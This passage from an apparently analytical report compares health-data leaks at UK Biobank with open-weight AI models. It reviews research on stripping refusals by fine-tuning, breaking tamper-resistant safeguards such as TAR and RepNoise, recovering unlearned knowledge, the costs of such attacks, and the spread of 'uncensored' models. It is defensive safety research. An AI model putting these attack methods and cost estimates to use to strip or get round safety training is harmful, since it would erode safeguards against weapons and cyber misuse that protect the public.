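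Taking the listings down did not remove copies that had already been downloaded. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the rules changed in 2024. Some 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Many may have deleted the data without filing the paperwork, but UK Biobank can't tell which. About 1,200 projects still legitimately held copies in April 2026, and the last of them may keep theirs until April 2027.

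Controlled access only partly solves the problem in claim 3, that nobody can recall existing copies. AOL had no right to recall its search logs from strangers who had copied them. UK Biobank's contracts let it demand deletion and audit institutions, which it is now preparing to do, but it can't tell from a contract whether someone has kept a copy on a drive at home.

Some researchers also leaked data by accident. Journals often require them to publish their analysis code, and a few uploaded participants' records along with it to public sites such as GitHub. A secure environment largely prevents this because researchers have no file to upload. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls ending downloads the most important of UK Biobank's changes, and the evidence supports that view, provided somebody checks the outputs.

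The committee goes further and says that with output checks in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". The checks should make it much harder to remove half a million records, but they won't stop someone from borrowing a login, reading records on the screen or selling a copy downloaded in 2019. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude more cautiously that oversight has to continue for as long as applicants use the data, because reviewing them before granting access is not enough.

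### Closure and staged reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April and stopped analyses that were running. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, at first planned to add "a strict limit on the size of files" that researchers could take out, as DW reported. UK Biobank later decided to keep the platform closed until it had stronger controls on what researchers could take out.

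The government published guidance in July on access to human genetic data for approved users, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Over the summer, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a return in stages from September:

1. Researchers with existing projects can work on the platform again if they and their institutions have completed their training, annual reports and deletions. They cannot take out any results.
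2. Later in 2026, staff begin checking results by hand and releasing them, with limited capacity.
3. By early 2027, an automated system checks most results, so that researchers can take out everything they need.

The planned reopening dates slipped. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explains that outside experts first had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to agree. Researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. On 22 October Collins wrote that an independent security company had approved the platform but that official approval was pending. On 13 November, nearly seven months after the closure, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, still described the reopening as yet to come. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites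 researchers to hear about "the staged reopening" on 16 December.

### Delay, exclusion and replication

The closure caused many researchers to miss deadlines for theses, conferences and funded projects. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months. According to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), the next new data will come in the first half of 2027, and UK Biobank is not yet accepting applications for new projects. Researchers who still held old downloads could presumably keep working, so the closure was most disruptive for those who had moved to the safer system.

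Much of this delay came from adding a missing control in a hurry rather than from controlled access itself, and it would have been shorter if UK Biobank had built the airlock before moving everyone to the platform. Output checks will remain expensive, though. UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it wants to automate most of the work. Automation adds a risk, because someone smuggling records out can try to disguise them to get past the software.

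There is less evidence on exclusion. To get access to UK Biobank's data, an institution needs a record of health research and must be in a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions, and each researcher must belong to a recognised organisation. These rules shut out journalists, independent scientists and new institutions, however good their questions are. UK Biobank is also ending other projects at two of the hospitals, so its bans affect people who did nothing wrong.

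Researchers on the platform also have to pay for storage and computing, while those with a download can use whatever computer they have. This is hardest on poorly funded groups, and a Wellcome grant has paid for computing credits to help them. But few poor universities could store UK Biobank's full genome data, which take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so a shared platform may let more people do that kind of research than downloads would. The platform lacked tools that medical imaging researchers needed, however, and UK Biobank had to create exemptions from its ban on downloads.

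Controlled access also makes published findings harder to check. Anyone who doubted a result from the Netflix data could download the file and repeat the analysis, and Narayanan and Shmatikov could test Netflix's promises without its permission. A scientist who doubts a result from UK Biobank has to apply, pay and wait. During the closure, scientists could not check results on the platform at all. A secure environment could partly make up for this by keeping the exact data and code behind each publication, so that an approved reviewer could rerun the analysis. An outsider who suspected the data holder of a mistake would still be unable to check.

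## Fine-tuning experiments: does safety training survive modification

UK Biobank can still cancel a researcher's login or change what its platform allows, but a developer can't do either once it has published a model's weights. Its safety training therefore has to work on other people's computers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a little further training largely removed the refusals of two widely used models, and that even training on harmless data weakened those refusals somewhat. Later experiments have mostly tested what a model can do once its refusals are gone.

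### Refusals and abilities

Fine-tuning could make a model more dangerous by removing its refusals or by adding an ability it lacked. If somebody removes a model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen, the model's answer will only be as good as the microbiology it learned in its original training. A model that learned little will comply but give useless instructions.

Removing a model's refusals is usually much easier than adding a new ability. Refusing is a general tendency that the developer adds late in training, and changing it for a few requests tends to change it for many others. The knowledge behind the refused answers is already in the weights. A new ability, such as troubleshooting a laboratory experiment, depends on many separate facts and on general skills like planning, which brief fine-tuning can't easily supply.

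### Knowledge behind the refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured refusals and knowledge separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, the largest about 800 times the size of the smallest. To measure refusals, they asked each model 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted how many it answered. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects and recorded which option each model gave the highest probability, so that a refusal could not hide what the model had learned.

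Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, while models with their refusals removed answered up to 95%. Knowledge scores hardly changed. In the Llama family, biology scores ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its knowledge score by the share of harmful questions it answers. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate before and after somebody removes the model's refusals. The table gives a rough calculation for two Llama models, using 5% and 95% for the share answered instead of each model's own rate.

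| | Smallest Llama model | Largest Llama model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge score in biology | 55% | 85% |
| Estimated help with refusals (× 5%) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Estimated help without refusals (× 95%) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The two models look about equally safe with refusals in place, so a developer that tests only the version it publishes would miss most of the difference between them.

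The gap probably grows faster than these numbers indicate. Each knowledge question has four options, so a model guessing at random would average 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, the knowledge scores become 40% and 80%, and the largest stripped model gives about twice as much help as the smallest, not about one and a half times as much.

The estimate is also crude because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on the dangerous task, and because two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. The fine-tuning that removed refusals also made the Llama models worse at trivia, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the larger models declined less. Another way of removing refusals had little effect on the quality of answers.

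### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues, OpenAI tried to teach gpt-oss-120b dangerous skills before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

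Researchers easily removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

Their main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The table shows how the biology version did on four tests.

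| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | Lower | One point higher | Similar to the best |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
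| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the long answers, the published model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the absence of refusals and to web browsing, so the two scores alone don't show that fine-tuning turned an ignorant model into an expert. On lab procedures, its weakest area, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert level even after training aimed at that skill.

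The cybersecurity results are a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning adds ability, because the original model never refused the tasks. Extra training improved its score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so a little more training was unlikely to fix the failures.

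More money for computing might not have helped much either. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on high-end processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, which is within the imagined attacker's budget range. Good training data may be harder to get. Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were fairly small and that collecting better ones requires experts in the field.

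### Comparisons with other open-weight models

OpenAI also estimated the marginal risk of the release by comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but not by much. In further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so these comparisons probably overstate how much gpt-oss added.

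Two of the rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that they were so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, even though the model itself had not become safer.

The forum post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* accepts that gpt-oss is not much more dangerous than its open rivals, but objects that OpenAI's biology tests do not rule out a high absolute risk from all models at this level. It estimates perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss will turn out to have met the High threshold, and a 35% chance for o3. These are guesses by one person, who tentatively supported the release. Someone with laboratory experience replied that written tests miss manual skills, such as using a pipette without contaminating a sample. That makes the results harder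 to interpret in either direction, because a high score would not prove that a novice could produce a weapon.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not published its threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered urgent. It did not adopt the sixth, which was to state clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share or explain them.

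The tests are also small. The one on unpublished lab procedures has 52 questions, and OpenAI uses the expert score of 36.4% as a warning level. With one try at each question, a model that answers 40% of such questions correctly on average would still score below the warning level about one time in four. Several tests that agree are much better evidence, but they would not detect a small difference in ability.

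### The Inkling test

In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusal behavior "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". The company therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with these tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

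This announcement is weaker evidence than OpenAI's study because it gives no scores and describes training the models to comply, not training them in dangerous skills. The test is a reasonable check for abilities hidden by refusals, but it doesn't measure how much capability a determined attacker could add.

The result is compatible with the large safety gaps that Dombrowski and colleagues found, because they compared each stripped model with its own safeguarded version, while Thinking Machines compared its stripped models with other companies' models. A model can have a large safety gap and still add almost no marginal risk if people can already download something equally capable.

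Comparisons of this kind can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new model scores three points higher on a dangerous skill than the best open-weight model before it. Every developer could fairly call the increase small, but after ten releases the best score would be 30 points higher. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn about this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend considering absolute risk too. Thinking Machines says that failing to advance the frontier is not sufficient reason to publish a model.

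### Refusal training and the four claims

The main difference from the data cases is that the weakness was known before release. Claim 2 requires a protection that seems sound at release and fails later. Qi and colleagues published their findings in October 2023, nearly two years before OpenAI released gpt-oss. On the day of release, OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then revoke access. The New York taxi commission, by contrast, apparently did not realize that anyone could undo its hashing.

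Llama 2 comes closer to the pattern, because Meta had published it only about three months before Qi and colleagues' paper. Even so, the attack needed no unexpected technique, since Meta had suggested in its guide fine-tuning the model for particular uses, and an attacker could do the same with a different goal. For models released since late 2023, the weakness of refusals was public knowledge from the start.

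OpenAI and Thinking Machines both assumed that refusals would fail and asked whether the model would still be tolerable without them, so claim 1, that the holder judges the protection adequate against known attacks, does not describe them either. As of mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with safeguards removed. Reporting only how often an intact model refuses is closer to Netflix's assurance to its subscribers, though it doesn't show that the developer believed the refusals would last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning.

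Claim 3 holds because neither company can recall its weights, but how much this matters depends on what the models can do without refusals. These two releases don't support claim 4. Both companies knew that refusals could be removed and published the weights anyway, although Thinking Machines plans to widen access to future models in stages.

### Casual misuse

Refusals are arguably still worth having because most people will never remove them. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive. Similarly, deleting names from a clinic's file won't stop an attacker with a voter list, but it keeps a researcher from accidentally learning a neighbor's diagnosis.

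This is a good argument for keeping refusals. Someone who asks a harmful question on impulse may give up when the model refuses, particularly if they are using an app that somebody else set up. The argument is much weaker for anyone willing to search for another download, since "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public, as Wallace and colleagues point out.

Refusals can also weaken without anyone intending it. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may damage the model's safety training without noticing, because the company tests only whether the model answers customers correctly. Tse and colleagues list this as an accident risk of open weights. The company's users would then have a less safe model than the one the original developer tested.

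None of these experiments measured how many people refusals deter. A 95% refusal rate on a list of harmful questions does not mean that refusals prevent 95% of misuse, since the people most likely to cause serious harm are also the most likely to look for a way around the refusals.

### Better-resourced attackers and later techniques

OpenAI's tests assumed a capable attacker, but not the most capable one imaginable. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might extensively retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result. Somebody else could then build on it for a harmful purpose, with the start-up having already paid for the hardest step.

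The review was also limited because METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and did not try training the model on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Doing so might not have helped much, since gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. That comparison is indirect, though, and they acknowledge that further training on the missing documents could still produce gains.

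No test can include a technique that nobody has invented, so Claim 2 could still come true for open-weight models. The failure would be in the developer's assessment of what the model can do rather than in its refusals. The released weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but people may find better ways to train it or connect it to software that makes up for its poor planning. Such software would play much the same role as new auxiliary information in the data cases.

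By then, stronger open-weight models will probably be available, so an attacker would have little reason to return to gpt-oss. But a new technique might well work on the stronger models too. If so, it could overturn many developers' assessments at once, including those that relied on comparisons with one another.

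## Durability tests: do safeguards built to resist tampering last

Developers never designed ordinary refusals to survive fine-tuning, but over the past few years researchers have proposed dozens of safeguards that are meant to. The record of these safeguards is the closest match to the history of anonymization, in which one group proposed a protection and another broke it. A developer can train a finished model against simulated attacks, try to erase hazardous knowledge from it, or keep that knowledge out of its training data.

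### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It is mainly meant to stop a model from regaining knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers assumed that an attacker can fine-tune the weights but won't use a significant fraction of the computing power needed to train the original model, because anyone with that much could train an unprotected model instead.

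TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses the hazardous knowledge. The developer then repeats this cycle hundreds of times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the original model's weights in the direction that would have made the attack less successful.
4. In the same adjustment, penalize any damage to the model's harmless abilities.

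In effect, the developer looks for weights that minimize

a × (average success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to harmless abilities)

and chooses a and b to set the balance. If b were zero, the developer could simply overwrite the model with random numbers, which nobody could misuse and nobody could use.

The results depended heavily on how the training measured an attack's success. When it rewarded large errors on hazardous text, the model learned to make them only at the beginning of an attack, and the attacker soon reversed them. Tamirisa and colleagues did better by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses over many possible next words. This uncertainty eventually lasted throughout the simulated attacks.

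TAR's developers tested it with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of fairly harmless expert knowledge related to weapons. Random guessing gets about 25% of the answers right. The developers originally claimed, based on tests with 28 attacks, that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of examples.

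### The retest in December 2024

TAR came out in August 2024. About four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that it was much weaker than the tests had suggested. Several of them had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning removes refusals.

Researchers repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random choices the software makes during training. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had raised the model's score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of the five runs for each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard was added.

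The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not wrong. But an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time. A tester who runs it once has a 60% chance of seeing it fail, but the chance of it failing five times in a row is only about 8% (0.6^5).

Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a safeguard that trains a model until its internal response to harmful questions resembles random noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But in some settings, the most successful of five repeated attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

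The format of the questions mattered too. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its full answers. Much of the knowledge was therefore available without any fine-tuning. A later TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it handled harmless biology questions badly.

Reporting an average also made TAR look safer. Twenty of the 28 attacks were variations of one approach on one dataset, and only two were of the most effective kind. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, close to the score from guessing, but a real attacker would use one of the two that work. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this weakness, though not in their main claim. In a revised version of their paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps,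 not thousands, in tests with up to 26 attacks.

The four-month lag is about the same as the lag for the patients in the Australian records. K-anonymity failed similarly, against attackers its designers had not modelled. TAR is weaker evidence for claim 2, that something new defeats the protection, because Qi and colleagues mostly repeated known attacks or changed them slightly. More thorough testing before publication would probably have exposed the problem.

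The failure also harmed nobody. Both safeguards were research prototypes built on Llama models that people could already download without them.

### Unlearning and knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer collects one set of text covering what the model should forget and another covering what it should retain, then trains the model to do badly on the first set without getting worse on the second. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model so that hazardous text no longer produces the same internal activity.

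A model can score low afterwards and still have the knowledge. Qi and colleagues suggest checking by fine-tuning the model on text that does not contain the knowledge, since this training could not restore what the model had lost. TAR relies on unlearning for its initial safeguard, and its model regained most of its score on the biology questions in this test. RepNoise failed a similar test with only 100 harmless examples.

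Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, which means unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one possible explanation for why small changes to the weights can undo unlearning. Each setting of the weights can be pictured as a point in a landscape, where lower ground means the model has forgotten more successfully. A common unlearning method ends at the bottom of a narrow hole, so even a small change moves the model back up the side. Some researchers therefore look for wide, flat low ground by training the model against the worst small change an attacker could make, an approach similar to TAR. The explanation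 is plausible, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes the underlying mechanism as poorly understood.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a language model is harder to tamper with if it never learned from documents related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models received all the text, while others received a version without those documents.

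O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judges the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. For most of the training data, they chose to remove too much rather than too little and discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

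The table compares filtering with circuit breaking on questions related to biological threats.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | Low scores | Low scores |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | Still low | Knowledge returned quickly |
| After fine-tuning on text related to biological threats | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Resisted less than a tenth as much |
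| With the answer in a passage in the prompt | High scores | Low scores |
| With both fine-tuning on such text and a passage | High scores | High scores |

The second row is the most informative because filtering passed the check that TAR and RepNoise failed. Training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, which is good evidence that the model had never learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing extra protection, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology helped the models guess the right options.

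### The price of 10,000 steps

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but running them is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that each attack costs $50. Four of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or between 8 and 9 processor-hours each, which they round up to 10 and price at $5 an hour. Evidently, no safeguard can make an attack on a model of this size very expensive.

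This price excludes the training text. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, and creating the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because the attacker would need experts to find and check it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is a serious obstacle.

Invented examples are enough to remove a model's refusals, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out takes correct text. Filtering is therefore closer to anonymization in one respect, since both become weaker when the necessary information is easy to find.

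### Protein models in October 2026

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the data left out of a model's training is public. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

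The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and it worked better in larger models. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only about 36% as much, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

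Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only $47 to $79 of computing. That model had about 4.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and cost three to six times as much to restore. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and the cost had risen more steeply between the smaller sizes, so the actual cost could be much higher.

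The result also has limits that matter for other models. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, not whether it could help anyone cause harm. They used one family of models and trained each version only once. The protein sequences were already in public databases, but the hazardous text that a developer removes from a language model's training data may not be public.

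Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied filtering that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They argue that a developer could later restore the missing content fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find this quite expensive. That may be right when only the developer has the removed text. If the adversary can download it too, their main expense is compute, which can be small.

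TAR failed because its designers overlooked an attack, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had already acknowledged that filtering's protection was not large in absolute terms. They reported the number of steps, tokens and hours of computing, and Maiwald and colleagues mainly showed how little those hours cost. Filtering is still the strongest of the three approaches, and Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one.

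### Information supplied at the time of use

A user can also get around filtering without changing the weights, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

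The passage has the same role as auxiliary information in re-identification. A developer can remove a paper from the training data but not from libraries, just as the clinic can't delete the chess club's membership list.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long task, where a novice may not know what to look for or how to combine ten papers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained in a field may search it better than a filtered one, as human experts search their field better than novices, so filtering would still have some value even when the model has web access. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

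### Where filtering works and where it doesn't

Filtering training data has worked best when developers removed most of a technical field, and poorly against general behaviors such as toxic language. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models were not consistently harder to tamper with. The researchers suggest that a dangerous procedure depends on precise facts found in a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request from almost anywhere.

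Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also failed for very narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can learn much of what it needs from the surrounding field. Nobody knows how well filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with little apparent effect, which shows that the details of filtering matter even within biology. It is hard to tell why the result differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. A company's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the company also reports what the finished model can do.

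### Requirements for a credible test

Casper and colleagues found that safeguards last far longer in their designers' tests than in tests by outsiders. Designers often report that a safeguard resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of harmful fine-tuning. In outside tests, the best safeguards added after the main training run have lasted only several hundred steps.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest of the recent tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason poses little threat. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models had extra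 safeguards, including TAR. This result concerns refusals, for which TAR's designers had reported only a marginal benefit, so it does not retest TAR's main purpose.

Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance to the rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and it doesn't promise that nobody can open the safe. A similar rating for a model would need at least four things:

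- **Attackers who know the defence.** Anyone can study published weights, and designers often publish their methods too. Testers should therefore look for attacks aimed at the particular safeguard, as well as running standard ones.
- **Several methods, with repeated runs.** The tests of TAR included many variations of one attack and few of the kind that worked best. Testers should report the most successful attack as well as the average, and check that the model still works afterwards.
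- **A stated budget.** A number of steps means little by itself, as the $50 estimate shows. The budget should cover computing, data and expertise. Prices fall, so testers should also give the amount of computing.
- **Outside testers.** A designer whose safeguard has survived every planned attack has little reason to keep looking for one that works.

The test should also show how long a safeguard lasts. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after. Suppose two models both give harmful answers after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but one model's safeguard failed at step 50 and the other's at step 900. A test run only at the end would rate them the same, although the second safeguard lasted much longer.

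Few developers publish the results of tampering tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release, although Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling. Tse and colleagues recommend worst-case tampering tests before release and audits by people with full access to the model. A company that followed this advice could learn that outsiders had restored a dangerous ability for $80 using public data. It would then have to treat the safeguard as absent when deciding whether to release the model.

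## Observation after release: what has happened to published weights

Tampering tests measure what an attacker could do with a model. Several researchers have also counted what people have publicly done with released weights.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 by changing the model on its own servers, so users didn't have to do anything. If it found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish corrected weights, but everyone who runs the model would have to download them, and anyone who had fine-tuned the old weights would have to repeat the fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that there is no guarantee users will switch, so the old version would probably stay in use.

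The same permanence helps people who depend on a model. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model can keep using that exact version for years. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which can leave scientists unable to repeat their own experiments.

### Copies without safeguards

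Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. They found 3,471 such versions published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 files that repackaged one of them, typically so that it would run on an ordinary computer.

The repackaging matters for claim 3, that nobody can recall existing copies, because deleting a stripped model leaves its repackaged copies online. Each stripped model had 2.4 such copies on average, mostly made by other people. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. If Hugging Face removed all three accounts, stripped models would be harder to find, but about 3,900 copies and the original stripped models would remain. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with the 936 copies it had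 published. Garcia and colleagues say that these models still circulate, but they did not measure whether fewer people use them, so their data don't show how much takedowns help.

Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025, so well under 1% had had their safeguards deliberately removed. This percentage is a poor measure of harm because one popular model can matter more than a thousand that nobody downloads. The average in El Emam and colleagues' review was a poor measure of risk for a similar reason.

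Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. An AI model sorted the programs in a single pass and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or malware. Nobody checked the accuracy of this sorting, so the true share could be quite different. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group. The programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

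One family of stripped models powered 30% of the programs, mainly because it was easy to install. Many users apparently care more about convenience than a model's ability, so an outdated model may stay in use longer than we would expect from its test scores.

### Licences that disappear

Some developers try to control their models through a licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance. About a fifth of the models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) had such restrictions. Standard open-source licences do not allow them.

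*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed licences along 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model and then to an application. Licences written for AI survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that restricts use. Of the 321 applications built on it that had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence, usually for a permissive one that lets people do almost anything. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) traced 880,057 models and found that half of those derived directly from Google's Gemma models had lost their licence information.

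Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels rather than what developers did with the models. An application's label may cover only its own code, and omitting the model's licence doesn't cancel its legal terms or show that anyone broke them. But the next developer may never learn that a restriction exists. UK Biobank's contracts were also hard to enforce, but it knew which institutions had signed them, whereas a developer that publishes weights usually doesn't know who has a copy.

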